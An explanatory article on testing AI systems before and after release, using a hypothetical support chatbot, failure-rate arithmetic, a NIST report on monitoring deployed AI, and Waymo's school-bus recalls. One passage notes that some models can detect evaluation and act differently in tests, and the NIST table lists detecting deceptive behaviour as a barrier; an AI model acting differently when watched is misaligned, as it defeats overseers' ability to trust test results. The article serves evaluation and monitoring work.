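# Testing AI systems across every phase of deployment

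## Deployment phases and what it means to cover them

A deployment phase is a period with its own users, setting, scale and version of an AI system. Testing across phases means collecting evidence about how the system behaves in each one, including those after release. Developers do most of their testing before release, on the uses they expect, but some failures appear only later, when many more people use the system, somebody changes it, or it has run for a long time.

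Suppose that an online retailer builds a customer-support chatbot on a general-purpose language model that it rents from another company. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls the company that makes such a model available the provider, and the company that builds it into a product the deployer. The payments company Klarna is a deployer because its customer-facing assistant uses OpenAI's models. This split matters for testing because the provider cannot foresee every use of the model and the retailer does not control the model.

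### The life of a support chatbot

During development, only the engineers use the chatbot. They give it questions from old support tickets, and most conversations last two or three turns. The tools it can call, such as an order database and a refund system, are dummy copies. The version changes almost daily.

Internal use comes next, when the retailer's support staff try the chatbot. They know the products and phrase their questions clearly, so they are easier for it to serve than the public. Before customers depend on the chatbot, the retailer can also run it in shadow mode, which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes as running a system on real inputs without letting it cause side effects. For example, the chatbot reads a live customer's message and drafts a refund, but the refund is not issued.

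In a limited release, perhaps 2 per cent of customers in one country get the chatbot. The inputs now include typing errors, angry messages and questions that nobody on the team thought of. The refund tool is live, with a low limit, so a mistake can cost somebody money for the first time.

Scaling means giving a system more users, places or tasks, or running more copies of it at once. The retailer opens the chatbot to all its customers, in five languages, and raises the refund limit. A mistake that happened once a month in the limited release now happens more than once a day. People who want to cheat the refund system also have more reason to study it.

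Adaptation is any change after release. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) lists what a team may modify: prompts, retrieval (the documents the system looks up), tools, policies, the choice of model, fine-tuning data, interfaces and fallback workflows. The provider may also replace the underlying model with a newer version. After any of these changes, the old test results come from a system slightly different from the one in use.

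Sustained operation is continued use, whether over one long conversation or over years. A single dispute about a lost parcel may run to two hundred messages in three weeks. Even if the software stays the same, the products, the returns policy and the customers' habits all change. This is called drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or in how those inputs relate to the right outputs. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, add that users adjust their behaviour to a system's outputs and that people find unintended uses after release, so earlier testing cannot fully anticipate what will happen.

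Finally, the retailer retires the chatbot. Someone else must take over open disputes, stored conversations still contain personal data, and other software may keep calling a service that no longer runs. This phase is easy to forget, but *AI Asset Management for Manufacturing (AIM4M)* (2025), a process model for AI in factories, includes retirement as a separate phase alongside ideation, development and operation.

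Real systems rarely pass through these phases once and in order. The retailer will probably rewrite the prompt during the limited release, and it may be scaling in one country while still piloting in another. The list is still useful because a tester can ask, for each phase, how the users, inputs, tools, version and length of use differ.

### Evaluation, coverage and gaps

Evaluation is the broadest term for this work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies it to any systematic assessment of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, how safe it is or what effects it has. According to its glossary, "evals" in industry usage most often means benchmarks alone. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of a benchmark as a procedure, problem or test for comparing systems with one another or with a standard. For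 language models, a benchmark is usually a fixed set of questions.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red teams search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse, often by looking for inputs that induce bad behaviour. Red-teaming does not depend on fixed questions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as any measurement of a system once it is in at least partial working operation. By this definition, monitoring of the chatbot begins no later than the limited release.

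Evaluation coverage is the share of the conditions a system will meet in each phase for which relevant test evidence exists. A coverage gap is a phase, or a condition within one, that the system will meet but no test represents. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) uses the term for one large instance, in which developers test in separate rounds before release while the released model keeps encountering new people, settings and attacks.

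Nobody can calculate the share exactly, because nobody can list every condition in advance. The share also depends on what is being counted. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, point out that software testers typically aim for uniform coverage of all possible inputs and outputs, whereas testers of AI systems aim to cover the way people will use the system after deployment. Weighting by usage is sensible, but it means that a condition that arises in one conversation in a million hardly affects the share, however bad the consequences.

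A phase can lack a test, or it can have one that represents it badly. If the retailer has never tried the chatbot on a conversation of more than ten messages, it has no test for long disputes. If it has checked the chatbot's German by machine-translating its English test questions, its test for German customers is a poor one, because real German customers use dialect words, cite German consumer law and ask about different delivery firms. A missing test is easier to notice than a bad one, because a bad test still produces a score, possibly a high one, and a manager who sees it has no obvious reason to look further.

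The remedy for a missing test is to write one, but fixing a poor test requires comparing its inputs with what users really send. Running the poor test on more questions of the same kind does not help. Kaur (2026) makes this point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* by separating sample size from distributional validity, meaning whether the test inputs represent the inputs in deployment. Data from a trial with real users improves the match only up to a point. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a beta test does not deal with shifts over time.

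### The coverage matrix

A coverage matrix shows what a team knows and does not know. Its rows are phases, its columns are possible failures, and each cell holds the available evidence. Here is a small one for the retailer's chatbot, with invented entries.

| Phase | Misstates the returns policy | Pays a refund outside the rules | Reveals another customer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 2,000 scripted questions; 31 wrong answers, now fixed | Not applicable: no live refund tool | Three-day red-team exercise; no leak |
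| Limited release | Staff review 500 real conversations a week | 10,000 test requests; no wrongful refund | Automatic scan of every reply |
| Scaling | Translated questions for four of the five languages | The same 10,000 requests, all by staff, none by practised fraudsters | Same scan, with no check that it works in the new languages |
| Adaptation | Scripted questions again after each change | None since the provider's last model update | None since the chatbot gained access to order histories |
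| Sustained operation | Monthly review of short conversations | None for conversations of more than ten messages | None for customers who return after months |
| Retirement | Not applicable | Not applicable | None: no check on access to stored conversations |

Cells that begin with "None" mark missing tests. Most of the evidence in the scaling row is weak because the tests do not closely resemble that phase. The adaptation row shows that evidence can become outdated. The retailer had a good result on refunds, but the provider then updated the model, so the retailer has to test again or argue that the update could not have affected the result. An entry of "not applicable" needs a reason next to it because it could otherwise easily hide a gap.

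Published grids of this kind use other axes. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) crosses three lifecycle phases (base model development, product development and post-deployment monitoring) with three methods: multiple-choice benchmarks, grading by another language model, and review by human experts. It recommends that clinical and development teams together set passing thresholds for each application based on its clinical risk, instead of using a universal cutoff. A grid of phases and methods shows which kinds of test a team has run, but a team can fill a whole row without testing for a particular failure.

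Williams and Scurrell use the user's life stages, from early childhood to later adulthood, as the rows of their grid, because they think developers test for a typical adult and release to everybody. One deployment phase can also contain very different users, so a single row may need splitting. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric of good practice for every stage of the lifecycle. The rubric covers how a team built and deployed a system as well as the results, so a high grade is partly evidence about the team.

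### The arithmetic of rare failures

A clean result in a cell, such as the 10,000 refund requests, still needs interpreting. If each use of a system fails independently with probability p, the chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has about a 10 per cent chance of catching it, and a test of 10,000 uses has about a 63 per cent chance. Over 100 million uses, the failure is practically certain to occur, and the expected number of occurrences is 10,000. A system can therefore pass a small test and still fail many times in a large deployment. According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

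The same formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate p when n tests produce no failure. The usual convention is to find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The exact answer, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small clinical trials, is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this approximation, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications.

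After 10,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound is therefore 3 failures in 10,000 uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the volume of use to get the number of incidents. If the retailer's chatbot handles 20,000 refund requests a day, its test result is compatible with up to 6 wrongful refunds a day. For an assistant with 100 million uses a day, the same result is compatible with up to 30,000 failures a day. These figures are upper bounds, and the true number may be zero.

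Lowering the ceiling on the failure rate by testing alone soon becomes impractical. To show, with the same 95 per cent confidence, that the large assistant fails no more than once a day on average, its developer would need 300 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of the assistant's traffic. Very small failure probabilities take very many trials to demonstrate, a general point that *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces back to work on software reliability in 1993.

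Kaur reaches a less pessimistic conclusion by asking how much a clean result should change someone's opinion. With 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely if the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 as it is if the rate is 1 in 2,000, so it barely distinguishes the two. Modest benchmarks are adequate for common failures, however. For a harm rate of 1 in 100, 299 clean prompts are enough to keep the risk of passing a bad system below 5 per cent, which is the 3/n rule again.

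For rare failures, Kaur argues for tests that better distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, rather than longer tests. For example, a red-team campaign might break an unsafe system nine times in ten and a safe one only once in ten. If one such campaign fails to break the system, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. These numbers are illustrative, and it is hard to know whether a real campaign distinguishes the two that well.

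A clean result also depends on what counts as a failure and how thoroughly anyone looked for it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* compared a strict definition, which counted only harmful outputs, with broader ones that also counted non-refusals and gibberish. Google's Gemma model did not refuse in about 14 per cent of its outputs, and the strict definition leaves those out unless they were also harmful. Medical reviewers face the same problem with drugs that appear to have no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part, and for how long. The question about duration also applies to a chatbot that has only had short conversations.

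Newer statistical methods let developers learn more from a given number of tests. Li and colleagues estimate the probability that the next use will reveal a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. Their bound stays valid even if a developer checks it after every test and stops once it is low enough. Jones and colleagues measure how likely each test query is to produce a bad output over many attempts, then extrapolate from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Developers using either method still need to know how test inputs relate to deployment inputs. Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution. Li and colleagues start from that assumption, then extend their method to cases where the distributions differ in known ways.

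The 3/n bound likewise holds only for conditions like those in the sample. It also assumes the tests are independent, so a hundred rewordings of each of a hundred questions give much weaker support than 10,000 separate questions. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists calculate the bound separately for subgroups such as age bands, and a tester can do the same for phases. If 300 of the retailer's 10,000 clean tests had been long conversations, the bound for long conversations would be 1 in 100, not 3 in 10,000. The matrix above includes no long conversations, so the formula gives no bound for them.

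## Why testing is concentrated before release

The retailer's matrix is missing tests only in its later rows, and real teams often have the same pattern. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked people who build, deploy, test and study AI systems what makes these systems hard to monitor after release. NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, reports their answers and gives a detailed account of the reasons for this pattern. The definition of monitoring above comes from the same document, by Rao and colleagues.

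### What NIST asked and what it heard

The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal staff (33 attendees), one for invited outside experts (26) and one with the NIST AI Consortium (157). About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. The hosts took notes instead of recording, so the published quotations are near-verbatim. They also reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and following references and attendees' suggestions until they had 87. They included papers that described a real case of monitoring or advanced the methods for measuring deployed systems.

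Rao and colleagues sorted what they collected into six categories of monitoring. The chatbot examples in this table are hypothetical, and the last column gives one problem that attendees or researchers raised in each category.

| Category | What it measures | Example for the chatbot | A reported problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of right answers about returns | Few reliable answers to check against |
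| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Outages and response times | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether customers understand the replies | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Attempts to trick the refund tool | Difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour |
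| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and policies | Handling of personal data | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Whether some groups get fewer refunds | No settled measures of benefit |

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop quotations than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. Security took up a larger share of the literature than of the quotations.

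The document also distinguishes gaps, barriers and open questions. A gap is an area that researchers have barely explored or that gets too little attention. For the retailer, one might be how customers change their questions after months with a chatbot. (A coverage gap, by contrast, is something that one team's tests miss.) A barrier is a known obstacle to good monitoring, such as privacy law that limits who may read the chatbot's conversations. An open question is one that the field has not settled, such as how often to test again. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the lines between these categories are blurry. Their document lists the detection of deceptive behaviour as a barrier, while NIST's *New Report*, the web page that announced the document, lists underexplored methods for detecting it as a gap.

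The inquiry is good evidence of the kinds of problem practitioners meet, but weaker evidence of how common each one is. The organisers asked people with an interest in monitoring to name gaps, barriers and concerns, so a long list was likely. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, although people could choose more than one role. Rao and colleagues say that pre-release evaluation is common and that good practice in later monitoring is only starting to develop, but they did not measure how much evaluation or monitoring takes place.

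### Counting research by phase

One rough measure is the number of research papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities. A keyword search, followed by a check with an OpenAI language model, identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A language model then sorted each into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract.

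The companies' papers were concentrated in two categories, alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) and testing and evaluation. Only about 15 to 35 per cent of company and university testing papers combined dealt substantively with systems after deployment, for example through user studies or live monitoring. A separate keyword search found that 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers covered high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which companies use as safeguards on live products.

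The 15-to-35 range, which comes from a footnote, is uncertain. Two language models searched titles and abstracts to produce it, and both left a large portion of the papers unclassified. The wider finding depends partly on category labels. One of the eight categories, "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", included some papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user too readily, even though they bear on everyday use. The figures of 4 and 6 per cent classify papers by subject, not by phase, so a benchmark paper that mentions clinicians counts as medical even if no clinician ever used the model. Strauss and colleagues also lacked 92 abstracts and did not collect papers from Meta's website.

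Published papers are an imperfect measure of how much testing happens. The sample leaves out system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and how they tested it, so it misses a good deal of pre-release testing. It also misses whatever companies learn privately from their live products. The first omission makes the share of testing done before release look too small and the second makes it look too large, and nobody outside the companies can say which effect is larger.

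A newer count shows a similar pattern for AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 355 papers on engineering these systems, all but 29 of them from 2025 or 2026. Testing and assurance featured in 215 papers, and maintenance and evolution in 49. Testing was the only stage covered in 126 papers, and maintenance the only one in 17. "Testing" here can include tests of a system already in use, but the review found that controlled evaluations were common and evidence from sustained operation was limited. The main count excludes 1,043 eligible preprints that lacked evidence of publication or acceptance.

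Other literatures look different. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits, found that 51.7 per cent of articles discussed the deployment stage. Most of that discussion was about what to do after something has gone wrong, such as rolling a system back. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) found that research focused more on controls that operate after development, such as drift detection and bias monitoring. This is largely because the review covers the field of running machine-learning models in production.

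Reviews of single industries found very little evidence from real use. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) counted 13 papers with experimental or field realism among 66 on language models for heating, ventilation and cooling in buildings, and only four of the 13 were pilot studies. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) found no evidence from sustained deployment in transport, using a demanding standard that required long-term operation, incident reporting and an independent audit. It also relied on public reports in English and probably missed private industry tests. The size of the imbalance therefore depends on which papers one counts, but published results from long-running systems are scarce.

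### Causes of the imbalance

Before release, somebody has to decide whether a system is good enough, and that person needs evidence by a certain date. The retailer's manager, for example, uses test results to help decide whether to approve the limited release. After release, nothing forces a similar decision, because the chatbot keeps running unless somebody stops it. The open questions in the NIST document include how often to re-evaluate a system, what should trigger a new evaluation and who should fix the problems it reveals.

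*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) describes AI assurance as built almost entirely around pre-release checkpoints. The paper argues for independent certification, so its writers have a reason to find current practice inadequate, but the questions practitioners brought to NIST fit their description. Competition adds to the focus on pre-release testing. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that developers in a race focus on high scores on well-known benchmarks and frequent releases, at the expense of understanding how a system behaves over the long term.

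Developers also cannot test uses they have not thought of. Raman and colleagues note that pre-release evaluations rely on assumptions about how people will behave and what they will use a model for. An attendee at one NIST workshop pointed out that the stakes change if the users turn out to be children or doctors. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, as an example of unforeseen use. Building tests from records of real use helps only partly. Strauss and colleagues point out that such tests draw on the known failures of older models and that somebody has to label every item in advance, so the tests cover only what researchers already know how to measure.

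Scoring is easier before release because testers can prepare the correct answers in advance. The retailer's engineers know the returns policy and can mark 2,000 scripted answers against it. In live use, a customer may ask whether a parcel will arrive by Friday, and the engineers can't mark the reply until Friday, and then only if someone checks the delivery. According to work that Rao and colleagues cite, correct answers for live data are often late, expensive or never available.

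The substitutes also have problems. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarises Pan and colleagues' 2025 survey of 306 practitioners, in which 74 per cent of the agents in production depended mainly on human evaluation. Reviewers are expensive, and a company cannot add them as fast as it adds users. Customer feedback is free but skewed. One NIST attendee expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or to answer them only when unhappy.

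Even complete data on outcomes may not settle whether a system works properly. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool's rate of false positives, people wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend, was higher among Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score implies the same chance of reoffending in every group. Both sides could cite the data because they had not agreed on a criterion. Before release, testers can at least choose a criterion and apply it consistently.

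Evidence about live use is also split among several parties. The retailer can see its customers' conversations and refunds but cannot inspect the model's inner workings. The provider can inspect them but may never learn whether a refund was right. Rao and colleagues report that a developer does not know how people use its model unless the deployer monitors that use and shares the information. Evidence is also missing when employees use AI tools through personal accounts.

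Logs can be inadequate even inside one company. Ge and colleagues describe a case at Anthropic, whose Claude Research product uses several agents to search in parallel. Users complained that it missed easy-to-find information. The team could not tell whether the cause was poor queries, a bad choice of sources or broken tools. They located the failures only after adding tracing, a detailed record of the system's steps, to the production version.

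Privacy limits how closely anyone can study a system in use, even with good logs. Benchmark questions usually contain no private information, but a customer's message may include a home address or a medical condition. Companies may need consent to share such records legally, and their promises to business customers may rule out sharing altogether. Rao and colleagues warn that removing names is not always enough, because timestamps and details of a person's activity can still identify them. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its Claude models, protects privacy by reporting overall patterns, which leaves out detail. In 2025 Strauss and colleagues noted that Clio covered users of Anthropic's own app but not businesses that used the model through its programming interface.

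Monitoring costs money for as long as a system runs, whereas spending on a pre-release test stops when the test ends. NIST attendees mentioned the costs of computing, human reviewers and long agent tasks in particular. One complained that an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from human-subjects rules. Monitoring is also hard to sell as an extra feature, since customers have little reason to pay for it unless they already see its value.

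Papakonstantinou and colleagues use the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to explain why monitoring goes unrewarded. Buyers who cannot tell a carefully monitored system from one that is only advertised as one will discount both sellers' claims, so the firm that paid for monitoring cannot charge more. Investors have the same difficulty. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess risk as good.

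Finding a problem can also be expensive, because detailed logs may reveal bias or privacy leaks and a company's opponents could use them in court. Strauss and colleagues therefore consider it economically rational for companies facing litigation and competition to be secretive about live systems. For some systems, companies have a legal duty to monitor, which changes these incentives.

People also tend to measure where data are easy to get. Attendees at the NIST workshops called this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. A team can download a public benchmark and have a score the same day. The effect persists after release. One attendee complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so a failure no journalist hears about may go uncounted. The counts of papers above are similarly limited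 because they omit unpublished work.

The causes affect developers and outside researchers differently. A developer that runs its own product already has the logs, so cost and incentives probably matter more than access. An outside researcher may be eager to study live systems but have no data. Unforeseen uses and missing answers would still be a problem if everybody had access, money and good intentions.

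### Whether early concentration is a mistake

Some of this concentration makes sense, because a failure that a developer finds and fixes before release harms no customer. Suppose the chatbot wrongly grants one refund request in a hundred. A few hundred test requests would probably reveal the fault before launch. If nobody ran them, the chatbot would wrongly grant about 200 refunds on the first day it received 20,000 requests.

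Repairs are also easier before release. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that developers have to correct a deployed model quickly while it is in use, which rules out retraining the whole model. Moving quality checks earlier, which software engineers call "shifting left", was common well before today's language models.

The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers a model learned in training. A company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall downloaded copies, and the people who hold them can fine-tune them, or train them further. One NIST attendee called such models harder to monitor and "impossible to retract". If a serious danger comes to light a month after publication, the developer cannot remove it from the copies already downloaded, so it has good reason to demand more evidence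 before release.

None of this justifies ending testing at release. The cost argument applies only to failures that testers could find before release, and they can find many failures only afterward. Before launch, the retailer cannot test how the chatbot will handle a returns policy that the company has not written yet, or a type of fraud that nobody has invented.

Early tests also get worse without later ones. Rao and colleagues argue that findings from live use should feed back into pre-release testing, and they cite a proposal to compare results from before and after deployment. If the retailer never reads real German conversations, it cannot learn that its machine-translated test questions were a poor substitute, and it will use them again on the next version. Some models can also detect when they are being evaluated and may act differently in tests, which is another reason to check test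 results against real use. Shifting left is compatible with this later testing. It is common in DevOps, an approach that joins software development with day-to-day operation, and software teams monitored their deployed systems long before the current generation of AI.

The reply is weaker for open-weight models, but it still holds. A developer that discovers a fault in published weights can warn users, release a corrected version and hold back its next model. Companies that host the model for others can act on the warning. Evidence is harder to gather because there may be no single organisation that sees how everyone uses the model. A partial solution is to offer the model through the developer's own servers first, so that evidence from real users arrives while the developer can still reconsider publishing the weights.

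It is harder to decide how to divide a fixed budget. A team that pays for monitoring may have to cut early tests, including some that would have caught a common fault. Neither Rao and colleagues nor Strauss and colleagues compared the cost of finding a failure in each phase, so their work does not show the right division. Spending nearly everything before release is still hard to defend because, by the arithmetic of rare failures above, extra prompts of the same kind soon add little. If the retailer read even fifty of its longest real conversations, it would have its first evidence about a condition its customers already encounter.

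## Scaling up: robotaxis in new cities and many agents running at once

Scaling can make earlier tests inadequate in three ways. Failures too rare to appear in a small trial start to happen every week. New places have conditions that the tests left out. Copies of the system also begin to affect one another or compete for the same safeguards, which cannot happen when a tester runs one copy at a time. Waymo's driverless taxis show the effects of rare failures and new conditions, and an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows what copies can do together.

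### Stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis. They must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and past the stop arm on the far side.

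The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), estimated the fleet at 2,000 vehicles, which together drove about two million miles a week. Given that mileage, the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

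Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed on 10 December 2025, explains the fault. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up certain vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in such events, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

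Twelve citations in 50 days, at two million miles a week, is about one per 1.2 million miles. By the formula for rare failures, a 100,000-mile trial would have had an 8 per cent chance of producing at least one. Violations were more frequent than citations, since the first event Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to a citation.

Most miles contain no school bus, however, so encounters with buses are a better unit. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said there were thousands of these a week in a statement to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If that means 2,000 a week, and the rate was the same in the autumn, there was roughly one citation per 1,200 encounters. A company can simulate several thousand bus encounters far more easily than it can drive millions of miles, but only if its testers think to include buses.

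### Expansion or a software version?

If new cities caused the failure, Waymo's cars should have passed more buses per encounter in those cities than elsewhere, both before and after the August release. If the software version caused it, the rate should have jumped across the whole fleet in mid-September. Waymo's account supports the second explanation. The company says the feature for keeping out of other vehicles' way already existed and the bad behaviour appeared only with the new release. This is Waymo's own analysis, but the company had the driving records and gave the explanation in a legally required filing.

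The timing is not conclusive evidence that the August release caused the violations. Few school buses run in summer, so some of the September rise may reflect the start of the school year. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, a period that begins before the release. If any of the nine happened in May, the release cannot explain it.

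Reports from particular cities also don't reliably show where the cars drove worst. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, and the school district reports violations to the police. A city without such cameras could have just as many violations and not know about them.

In December 2025, NHTSA requested data that could distinguish between the two explanations. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, where the vehicle had operated, and which software version was running in each incident. It also asked whether the system treated school buses differently from place to place. An investigator could largely determine which explanation was right by comparing violations per encounter across cities and software versions.

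On present evidence, the software version explains the autumn 2025 cluster better than expansion does. Expansion still mattered because it meant that cars running the faulty version encountered more buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000.

Flooded roads are a clearer case of conditions that vary by place. In May 2026 Waymo filed another recall (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) because on faster roads its cars might slow down for a dangerously flooded lane but not stop. A flood test on slow streets could have missed this. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, describes an empty Waymo car that drove into floodwater in San Antonio in late April. Waymo then removed roads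 with a high flood risk from its service areas while it worked on a fix. That is a reasonable way to handle a gap in test coverage, since a system does not need to be tested for conditions it will not meet.

### Violations after the fix

Austin's school district similarly asked Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off. In a letter of 20 November 2025, the district reported five school bus incidents that month after Waymo's software updates (Republic World, *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses*, 2026). Waymo refused, believing that its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

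Some of the five cars may not yet have had the final update, because the rollout lasted until 17 November, but that cannot explain the incidents in January. Blad reported that the district had documented 23 violations between the start of the school year and the end of January, including some after the December recall.

At least one of these later incidents had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on a wide, undivided road. It then sent a query to remote assistance staff, who advise the cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and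 the car drove past the extended stop arms.

The car had stopped correctly, but the remote worker meant to resolve its uncertainty gave the wrong answer. The car could have passed a test of the driving software alone. Testing the whole service means including the remote staff, with the same video and number of waiting cars they have on a working day.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

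The cars may have improved even if most of the incidents came after the fix, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks and the period since the fix is much longer. If the cars illegally passed 20 buses in those nine weeks and 30 in the next thirty school weeks, most incidents would follow the fix even though the weekly number had fallen by more than half. Still, the repeated violations show that the November update did not solve the whole problem. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

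Waymo also argues that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. CBS News quotes Peña as saying that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. In the January incident, five human drivers passed the same bus. But human-driven cars vastly outnumber Waymo's, so comparing their 10,000 violations with Waymo's total of about two dozen means little without knowing how often each group encounters school buses.

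Peña told The Robot Report that Waymo has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. If that is right, it is strong evidence about how dangerous the cars are overall and deserves more weight than a count of citations. But encounters with school buses are a small part of driving, so the cars could have a low crash rate and still handle buses badly.

Unlike a human driver's mistake, a software fault can reach thousands of cars in one release, and one update can remove it from all of them. Waymo found one such fault through its own monitoring and updated the fleet in under two weeks. It then issued a recall after reviewing how often human drivers make the same mistake.

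### When copies share a safeguard

Remote staff can also become a bottleneck. If 1,000 cars each send one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, about eight people, all fully busy, could keep up. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and every car starts sending a question every five minutes, the service needs 100 people. A test with one car would miss this shortage because an employee would always be free to answer.

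Cautious behaviour that is only a nuisance in one robotaxi can close a road when dozens do the same thing, as a blackout in San Francisco showed in December 2025. Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights and blocked streets, according to HeadTopics, and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. At least 63 cars needed manual retrieval.

The retailer's chatbot could have a similar problem. It scans every reply for other customers' data, and on a busy day the scanner may fall behind. The software must then either hold the reply back or send it unscanned. The engineers may not know which it does if they have only tested one conversation at a time. Load can also change the replies. Servers often process several users' requests together, and the grouping can slightly alter the arithmetic inside a language model, so the same prompt may produce a different answer.

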